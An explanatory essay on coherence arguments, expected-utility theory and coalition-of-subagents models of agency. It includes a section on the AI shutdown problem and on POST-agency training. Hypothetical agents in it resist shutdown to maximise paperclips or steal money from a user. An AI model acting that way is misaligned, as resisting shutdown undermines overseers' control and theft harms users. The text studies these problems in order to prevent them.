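# Are agents better modeled as coalitions of subagents than as single utility maximizers?

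## Why expect a capable agent to act as if it had one utility function?

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that have the aims people want them to have. Much of its theory borrows a model from economics in which an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, and many alignment researchers have held that any sufficiently capable AI system will act like one. Others prefer to model an agent as a coalition of subagents, parts that one can usefully describe as having aims of their own. The subagents' joint procedure (a veto, trade, bargaining or a vote) determines what the whole agent does.

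The choice of model matters because the classic picture of dangerous misalignment assumes a single maximizer. If a powerful maximizer's utility function leaves out something people value, the maximizer will sacrifice that thing for any gain, however small, in what the function does include. It will also have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. A coalition might act differently, for instance if a member that cares about the omitted thing can veto what the others want to do.

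Arguments on this subject often conflate three claims. The first, about representation, is that the agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. The second, about mechanism, is that something inside the agent stores or computes those utilities and produces the choices. The third is a forecast that training, competition or the agent's own reflection will turn it into a maximizer even if it does not start as one. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. A company's board may set prices exactly as a profit-maximizer would even though no director cares only about profit, and the company may stop doing so when two directors retire. Mathematics can sometimes settle the claim about representation, but the other two need evidence about how particular agents work and what shapes them.

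### Preferences over gambles

The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when a set of preferences fits a utility function. Their agent has preferences over gambles, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They put four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
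- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z (and likewise with "likes at least as much as" in place of "prefers").
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. No outcome is so good or so terrible that the tiniest chance of it swamps everything else.

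By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

It helps to see where the numbers come from. Take an agent whose best outcome is a week at the seaside and whose worst is a week of flu, and set their utilities at 1 and 0. Now ask how likely the seaside would have to be, with flu as the alternative, for the agent to be indifferent between that gamble and a quiet week at home. The axioms guarantee an answer. If it is 60%, the week at home has utility 0.6. Next, offer the agent a coin flip between home and flu. Independence lets us swap "home" for the gamble the agent finds equally good, which turns the coin flip into a 30% chance of the seaside. So the agent will take the coin flip over a straight 25% chance of the seaside and turn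 it down for a straight 35% chance. Every gamble boils down in this way to one probability of the best outcome, and the higher probability wins. (The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer.)

People break these rules, especially independence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both choices, because the first requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 million to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second requires the reverse.

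The utilities are a compact summary of the agent's preferences. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many gambles, but ten numbers are enough to rank them all. The theorem doesn't require the agent to contain or consult those numbers, and it doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates an axiom.

### From the axioms to a forecast about AI

To predict that a capable agent will obey the axioms, one has to show that breaking them leaves the agent worse off. The usual demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the better item. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny, and the agent accepts. It then pays a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for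 A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Refusing every trade would have left it with A and the three cents, so the agent has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

This pump targets transitivity only. The coherence argument generalizes from it:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
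2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI. He aimed to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern result from an absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. In later work on the "basic drives" of AI systems, he predicted that such systems would distill their goals into utility functions and then protect those functions from modification. This prediction assumes that the systems have goals to distill.

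Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument central to that institute's view of AI risk. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with a sceptic's question: nobody has seen an advanced AI, so why suppose it would reason with anything resembling probabilities? Yudkowsky answers that there are good reasons beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience. Yudkowsky's summary of the argument, which Richard Ngo reproduces in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), is more guarded than the syllogism above. In it, Yudkowsky argues that violations of coherence correspond to destructive or dominated behavior, and that strong, general optimization should remove the violations that are easy enough to compute for a human to predict them. Humans should therefore not expect to foresee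 any particular violation. An AI could still be incoherent in ways that are too subtle for people to spot or not worth the resources to fix.

MIRI's more recent public case is plainer. *Resources for Chapter 3*, online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, links being able to do sufficiently impressive things to wanting things. "Wanting" here means reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It has nothing to do with feelings. This claim is easier to believe than the one about utility functions, and it fits more kinds of agent, since a well-run committee can also steer reliably.

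The premise under most strain is the first. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes it, chiefly because of completeness.

### Demski's two revisions

In 2018, Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agency at MIRI, proposed a different foundation, the complete class theorem from statistics. Demski found it more persuasive than money pumps because it concerns how well a policy does across the situations an agent might face and doesn't require a trader who tries to exploit the agent.

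Suppose, for example, that an agent does not know whether it will rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, going without is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, and holding a newspaper overhead is worth 3 in the rain and 6 in the dry. The newspaper beats the umbrella in dry weather and beats going without in the rain. But an agent that flips a coin between taking the umbrella and going without gets 4 on average in the rain and 7.5 in the dry, which is better than the newspaper in both cases, so the newspaper is dominated. No expected-utility maximizer would choose it either, because the umbrella has the highest expected value if the probability of rain is above 5/13, going without does if it is below 5/13, and the newspaper does not at any probability.

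By the theorem, every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities over the possible situations. Because the agent can randomize, the achievable payoffs form a shape without dents. An undominated policy's payoffs lie on the outer edge of this shape, so a straight line can be drawn through that point with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of rain and dry weather, and these weights behave like probabilities.

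This theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it derives only the probabilities. The utilities, the 8s and 5s, were assumed at the start, so the agent already had complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each situation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable agent needs a single scale of value. The same geometry also works with people in place of weather, which is why Demski saw in it a clue to how a collection of agent-like parts could come to act as one agent.

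Demski's second revision, from 2020, concerns what utilities attach to. On the usual picture a utility function takes in a complete world, a full specification of everything that ever happens, and returns a number. No agent inside a world can hold such a description in its head. Demski favored a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which utilities attach to events, such as "we have a picnic tomorrow". The utilities have to fit together by averaging:

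U(picnic) = P(rain | picnic) × U(picnic and rain) + P(dry | picnic) × U(picnic and dry)

If the chance of rain is 25%, and a wet picnic has utility 2 and a dry one 10, the picnic has utility 8. The agent can split events as finely as it likes without ever having to specify complete worlds.

Assigning utilities to events allows for some preferences that the usual picture handles badly if the utility function must also be computable. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button eventually, no matter when. In the usual picture, the utility of a complete world is 1 if a press ever occurs and 0 if none does. But a program reading the history day by day could never return the 0, because the press might come tomorrow. An agent with utilities over events can instead value the event "someone eventually presses the button" and revise its probability as the days go by. Demski's agent still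 ranks everything on one scale, so this doesn't support the coalition model. It makes the single-utility model more believable as a description of how an agent works, since a finite mind could work this way.

### The robot that only twitches

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. He argued that even if capable agents act as expected-utility maximizers, nothing follows about what they will do.

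The proof starts with any agent's policy, meaning the action it would take after each possible history of the world. Let the utility function U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can beat that. (If some actions would end the game early, utility must stay at 0 after the first deviation. Otherwise an agent might deviate once to survive and collect more utility later.) Shah's example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. It has no plans, gathers no resources and would not resist being switched off, yet it perfectly maximizes the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

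If outcomes are whole histories, no agent's choices can be shown to contradict each other, because each history happens at most once and the agent never faces the same choice twice. Ngo, who later proposed a model of agents as coalitions, works through one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler has circular preferences and has wasted $150 if outcomes are places, but may simply like round trips if outcomes are histories.

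Ngo finds that requiring outcomes to be states of the world at a single moment rules out some sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and possibly no single snapshot of the world would show whether that happened. The requirement also does not fully restore the money pump, because the traveler comes home older and with new memories, and no axiom forbids caring about those differences. The traveler example does not depend on the exact definitions behind Ngo's analysis, in which Ngo later lost confidence while still standing by its main point.

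Shah's construction therefore settles the claim about representation, but the result is uninformative because it holds for every agent. Even the twitching robot, or a coalition whose members constantly disagree, behaves in a way that fits some utility function over histories. People worry about a narrower class of fairly simple utility functions that concern how the world turns out, and the axioms do not single out that class.

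Yudkowsky has replied that training would remove a preference for going in circles. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns reward, and the reward usually depends on later results, so a system that wastes energy going in circles will score badly. This seems right for systems whose training rewards results over long stretches of work, as much current training does. But the argument now rests mainly on how people build AI, rather than on the theorem. Shah never denied that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he disputed the claim that mathematics alone shows they must.

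### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's construction but denied that it makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence arguments matter if they make some behaviors more likely than others, even if they rule none out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, which an outsider may miss when reconstructing its behavior in a way that makes it look coherent.

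Grace imagines an assistant program buying a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a plan that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and has given up the mornings it paid extra for. One can invent a utility function that makes this ideal, such as one that values agreeing to offers. But suppose the program actually wants its user to have money and a gym membership, preferably a better one, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is giving money away by its own standards, and it has a reason to change.

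Pressure toward coherence can act in three ways. The agent may make itself more coherent, its designers or a selection process may favor more coherent versions, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. Grace discusses only the first in detail, and expects the agent's values to end up close to where they started. For example, a creature that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Because it wastes less after settling, it is more effective at pursuing what it wanted before, and so looks more goal-directed.

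Shah answered that this argument starts from an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, and so assumes much of the goal-directedness from the start. That objection is fair, and Grace partly concedes it, since it is not obvious that coherence arguments apply at all to a creature with nothing like preferences. Her reply does hold up for an AI that cares about things, even confusedly, but it is unclear how far it extends. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group Grace founded, likewise finds no logical route from coherence to goal-directedness. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and Grace points out that humans still exhibit the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, though software may be much easier to reform than people are.

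One of Grace's examples applies directly to coalitions. Two couples are each sitting in a car in their driveway. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's trip. A single utility function that favors staying put would fit both couples' behavior. Grace expects the second couple to resolve their conflict eventually and drive off, because of the pressure toward coherence. But they could do that by taking turns, without coming to share one ranking of mountains and seas.

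## Can an agent avoid exploitation without a single utility function?

The couple who can't agree on a trip waste their afternoon, but a trader would struggle to run a money pump on them because either partner can veto any plan. In 2019, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, built a general model of agents on this kind of veto.

### The pizza committee

Wentworth describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No series of trades can bring this agent back to the pizza it started with, because it never accepts a trade that it would pay to reverse.

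No utility function over pizzas fits an agent that refuses to trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom. If either had higher utility, the agent would give up the other to get it, so their utilities must be equal. If the agent prefers pepperoni with a few olives to plain pepperoni, then the pizza with olives must also have higher utility than mushroom, and the agent should trade mushroom for it. An indifferent agent would make that trade, but this one still refuses. It has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options, so its preferences violate completeness.

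A committee of two can model an agent's preferences among pizzas. One member values only pepperoni and, slightly, olives, while the other values only mushroom. The committee accepts a trade if neither member loses by it. Cheese pizza scores 0 for both members, pepperoni or mushroom alone scores 1 for the member who values it and 0 for the other, and a pizza with both toppings scores 1 for each. The committee therefore accepts any trade from cheese to one of the other pizzas. The mushroom member vetoes a trade from mushroom to pepperoni, with or without olives.

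Wentworth showed that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The order dimension is the smallest number of members needed. An agent with one complete ranking has order dimension 1, and the pizza agent has order dimension 2. An agent that welcomes every extra topping but never gives one up for another needs one member per topping, so ten toppings require ten members, even though they allow 1,024 different pizzas.

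This is a result about representation, so the agent need not contain any such members. Wentworth conjectured that committee-like behavior should still usually come from committee-like parts, because evolution can change the members of a committee and still get an agent that avoids cycles, whereas most changes to other designs would introduce cycles. Wentworth thought the real test would be to look for subagents inside bacteria or trained neural networks.

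Wentworth was most interested in the real-world case of financial markets. Efficient markets leave traders no easy profits, yet a market needn't have a utility function. Suppose the price of gold doubles and then falls back, moving wealth from traders who bought at the top to those who sold. Every price is back where it started, but the market as a whole may now hold a different mix of assets, because the people who gained wealth have different tastes from those who lost it. The market's choices therefore depend on a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth. The market will never choose to move from one distribution to another, because the traders who would lose wealth would refuse. The argument is informal, and two researchers who searched the economics literature for a general proof found none.

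Wentworth's result covers only choices without chance, but economists had already proved something close to what he needed for gambles. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found that some utility function agrees with every preference the agent has, although it also ranks pairs that the agent does not. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided these extra rankings by using a set of utility functions. They showed that if preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity, the agent likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The set is equivalent to a unanimous committee of expected-utility maximizers, though the committee may need infinitely many members.

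### A contract to drop the vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) credit Nate Soares with the decisive argument that a committee with vetoes misses gains its members could get by agreeing in advance to veto less.

In their example, David and John share a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

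To see what they lose by this, suppose they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and get one offer to swap it for anchovy. The other three quarters of the time, they start with anchovy and get one offer to swap it for pepperoni. The table gives the chance of ending up with each topping and each person's average utility.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
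| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John drops his, David drops his one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Dropping both vetoes hurts David because he gives up anchovy too often. The randomized contract works because anchovy turns up exactly as often as before, and the only net change is that they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both of them prefer.

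The same trick works whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, a pattern that every preferential gap creates. The system adds a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another, setting the probabilities so that C comes up as often as before. This shifts some probability from A to B. A system with no such set of three options left already acts as a utility maximizer, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable and that a group of maximizers will tend to become a single maximizer through contracts among its members.

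That is a forecast, and for it to come true someone has to enforce the contract, because David will want to back out whenever the draw goes against him and pepperoni is on offer. The parties also have to agree about the odds. If mushroom came up only one time in ten, the same contract would lower David's average from 2.8 to 2.7. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that beliefs may differ, and suggest that bets or insurance might solve the problem. They also concede that the members in their model are oddly short-sighted, because they ignore later offers when they trade but think hard about them when they sign the contract. They think this fits cases where evolution, a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand.

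If a contract could turn a market into a single utility maximizer and make every trader better off, a financier could arrange it and take a fee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore challenge economists to accept either that real markets already behave like one agent or that there is money to be made. But such contracts may be missing because they are expensive to write and enforce. If so, the pressure toward a single utility function is real but can fail to produce one for a very long time.

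### What the theorems assume

Earlier in 2023, Elliott Thornley had attacked the coherence argument's first premise, which links dominated strategies to expected utility, by examining each of the theorems people cite for it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and similar ones by Leonard Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey do not involve dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation.

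The remaining argument is based on money pumps. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a pump for each of the four axioms, but the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the pump for completeness, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

Suppose an agent prefers having a Fabergé egg (A) to having the egg and one dollar less (A-minus), but can't rank either option against having its wedding album (B). The agent holds A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and again the agent may accept. It would then hold A-minus when it could have kept A.

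The agent is permitted, but not required, to take each of these steps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A would then keep the album when the trader offers A-minus. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A-minus to the album.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A and later faces B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, which leaves C, even though C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A instead of going on to the later choice.

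The policy makes the agent's choices depend on its past. Offered B or A-minus with no history, it might take either, but after turning down A it may take only B. Gustafsson regards such dependence on the past as irrational. Thornley answers that engineers needn't care whether philosophers would call the agent rational, as long as it can make a plan and stick to it. That seems the right standard for a forecast about AI, since the coherence argument rests on losses and this agent suffers none.

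### Petersen's rule and the drift toward completeness

Thornley's policy protects an agent against bad sequences of swaps, but David and John's loss is in the odds over toppings, which an agent can avoid only by comparing whole plans. Petersen (2023) gives a rule for doing this, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent first rules out any plan still open to it that it ranks below another open plan. Among those left, it avoids any plan that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. It may choose freely from the rest.

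Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by choosing carelessly among options it can't rank. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are invulnerable. This holds under uncertainty, even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterward, as long as the agent reasons backward from the end of the decision. The agent's preferences needn't be fully transitive, but no cycle of "at least as good as" can contain a strict preference. Without the rule's clause about earlier points, an agent that reasons backward can still end up with a dominated outcome.

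If randomized plans are available, a similar rule applied to the pizza pair would immediately eliminate the double veto, since the one-in-three plan is better for both members. The pair could then follow the better plan without changing what either of them wants. But to an observer, the pair would behave much as it would under the contract. The real disagreement is over whether such an agent keeps its incomplete preferences in any sense that matters.

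Petersen calls the drift toward complete preferences "trammelling". In a section written with Eric Chen, he argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. For example, a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water might set off toward the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay, because both plans were acceptable when it chose.

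Unforeseen options can force an agent to act as if it had a preference it lacks. Suppose the mule turns down a large bale of hay, walks to the water, and finds a small bale there as well. It can't rank the small bale against the water, but it may not take the small bale because it has already refused a better one. It has to drink, as if it preferred water. Petersen proves that this never happens if no new options appear. If they do appear, and the options fall into separate kinds that the agent can rank within but not across, at least as many options always stay open to free choice as there are kinds. In the mule's case, the best hay and the best water both stay open.

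Wentworth replied that this defines the problem away, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling has happened at the start. On this view, an agent with a shutdown button might settle at random on a future in which nobody presses the button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen answered that an agent with several acceptable plans doesn't mind which of them comes about, and so has no reason to shift the odds between them. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had narrowed the question to whether the agent would decline to spend resources on influencing whether the button is pressed, while still spending them on better results within each case. Petersen saw no reason to think his rule would prevent this behavior, but had not yet worked out how the rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's design.

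Wentworth is right that an engineer should care about what the agent does after it has chosen. But this doesn't show that the gap closes, because a mule that chose hay arbitrarily need not give up anything to keep the water out of reach. Whether an agent would do so depends on how it handles probabilities, which Petersen's rule alone does not specify.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley wanted incomplete preferences to help solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Complete preferences make this hard. If such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, making the long one slightly better gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and making it slightly worse gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown. An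 agent with a preferential gap between the two lives still prefers neither after such changes.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can have any preferences between lives of the same length, but has none between lives of different lengths. When it has no preference, it chooses at random, whereas Wentworth's pizza agent keeps what it has.

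In response to the worry that an agent choosing at random might resist shutdown, Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice between a life that is certainly short and one that is certainly long, because every real option leaves some chance of each. The agent only decides how to spread the probability. An agent with no preference among lengths of life won't give anything up to change its chances of a longer one, just as someone with no preference among ice cream flavors won't bribe the server to rig the wheel that picks one.

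For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips might have to choose between allowing and resisting shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping later with 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip's worth of resources but reverses the odds, so the agent has a 10% chance of stopping early with none and a 90% chance of stopping later with 2. On average it makes 1.2 paperclips by allowing shutdown and 1.8 by resisting, so an expected-paperclip maximizer resists. The POST agent compares only outcomes with the same stopping time. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether it stops early (1 rather than 0) or later (3 rather than 2), so it allows shutdown.

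Wentworth interprets this design as a committee with one member for each possible moment of shutdown. Every member is better off if the agent doesn't resist shutdown, so they vote unanimously against resisting. But Thornley also proves that, under some further conditions, the agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect how long it will live. Its preferences are then complete over all the choices it will face in use. The incomplete preferences are used in training to produce an agent that behaves like a single maximizer but, by design, ignores its influence on when it shuts down.

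An agent that ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown can make bad choices. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares about its user's bank balance and can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly, and it brings in another $100 if it survives. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley notes that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. An agent might still block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button.

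To train such agents, Thornley and collaborators lower the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and keep the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to randomize. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found that simple agents moving around a grid learned to pursue their goals well at each length and to choose randomly between lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger reinforcement-learning agents and to small language models such as Qwen3-8B. They then tested the language models on a kind of problem absent from training, in which a model could give something up to influence when it would shut down. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained on an ordinary reward, and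 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain from it. All four models tested improved, so training can instil some of this neutrality. But a reduction of that size is still far from an agent that never resists, and the tests don't show whether the neutrality would survive in a much more capable system with reasons to revise its own preferences.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the neutral agent gives up too much. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he describes a grid in which the agent has two moves to collect coins but gets three more moves if it steps on a certain button. An ordinary agent steps on the button and collects both coins. The neutral agent randomizes between the short game and the long one, and would do so however many coins the long game offered. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only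 with the best possible play at the length it happened to get. The example fits the grid experiments, where the agent can choose a length. It applies less directly to Thornley's deployed agent, which doesn't randomize between lengths, but the thief example shows that the deployed agent also loses something by being neutral.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest. Those theorems assume an agent that doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. A dog that wants to eat something it finds on a walk may still prefer to drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cared about people's wishes might prefer to shut down when asked, and might also take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. How much this helps depends on whether training reliably produces such an AI, and Thornley designed POST as a defense in case it doesn't.

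A rival design lets the agent rank short lives against long ones and gives up continuity instead. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. They use incomplete preferences to model humans. People who rate AI answers usually have to pick the better of two even when they can't rank them, and may pick differently the next time. An AI that assumes complete preferences will interpret this inconsistency as irrationality, and Benavoli and colleagues show that it may then have less reason to defer to the people it is supposed to obey.

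## What do several agents become when they merge into one?

Once David and John have signed their contract over pizza toppings, they act much like a single agent. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, such an agent maximizes a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, with weights that never change. His proof requires that each member satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's own preferences satisfy them too, and that everyone agree on the probabilities. The group must also respect unanimity, meaning that it prefers one gamble to another if the first is at least as good for every member and better for someone.

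Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. They compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry, so the group must be indifferent. If two coconuts have a group utility of 0, then the group utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is the sum of the group utilities of each gift when the other person gets a coconut. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group must rank the options as Ann does, so Ann's part of the sum is Ann's own utility times some weight.

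The best argument that a merger produces a single maximizer is Demski's umbrella argument, with people in place of weather. Unlike Harsanyi's argument, it doesn't assume that the group obeys the axioms. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. Agents that merge have good reason to want such a policy, since under any other they would miss a chance to help one member without harming the rest. If the merged agent can randomize, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

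### One cake for two people

Suppose Alice and Bob merge and then receive a cake that they can't cut. Each has utility 1 for getting it and 0 for going without. If Alice's weight is w and she gets the cake with probability p, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p). This is highest if Alice always gets the cake when w is above 1/2, and if Bob always does when w is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so even a tiny bribe could change its choice.

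This indifference can work well if there are many cakes and the cost of supplying each person varies. The agent gives each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, and on average both get more than they would have alone. Richard Ngo objects that both then have a reason to misreport their costs, and that whoever turns out to be expensive to supply has a reason to back out.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. Bargainers should choose the option with the highest product of their gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. For the cake, the product is p × (1 − p). It is 0 if either person is certain to get the cake and highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4, so Alice and Bob should flip a coin. The rule doesn't require comparing Alice's enjoyment with Bob's, because measuring Alice's utility in different units multiplies every product by the same number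 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, built a theory called geometric rationality around such products. A group that follows it violates independence. The group is indifferent between Alice having the cake and Bob having it, but strictly prefers a coin flip between the two, whereas independence requires it to be indifferent among all three. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because the utility of a gamble is an average of its prizes' utilities, which can't exceed the highest of them.

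Garrabrant defends the violation with a story about a married couple choosing a city. To put numbers on it, suppose Atlanta is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 1 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Between Atlanta and Boston they choose Boston, because multiplying their two values gives 4 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta. Then suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California and they need a fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's average is 1.4 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. With Boston, the averages are 1 and 8.8, for a product of 8.8. The couple therefore plans on Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, although they would have chosen Boston if California had never been an option.

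A trader might wait for the bad news and then offer to sell them a switch to Boston. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because Bob's good chance at California was already his share. Like Thornley's agent with its Fabergé egg, the couple avoids the money pump because their past limits their later choices. But Bob would now be happier in Boston, so the arrangement lasts only if he keeps his word.

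### Can fairness go into the outcomes?

The economist Peter Diamond had already raised this difficulty for Harsanyi in 1967. If two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, many people think it is better to draw lots than to just pick one of them. The philosopher John Broome answered that a description of the outcome should include how the patient got the kidney. Getting it through a fair draw is then a different outcome from being picked without one, and a maximizer can prefer the draw. Similarly, the couple could assign different utilities to Atlanta after a failed job application and Atlanta when there was never a job.

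Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this reply but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether one can do so without contradiction. They favor a theory in which people value chances for their own sake. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, a lottery is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one patient is worth only 1. A planner who adds up these values will hold the lottery.

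Broome's reply does save the claim about representation. But as Shah's twitching robot showed, the more history an outcome includes, the less a utility function rules out. Including a single coin flip or job application adds only a little history. Even so, knowing that the couple bargain for fair shares is more useful for predicting where they will move than knowing that some suitably detailed utility function fits them.

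### When the members disagree about the facts

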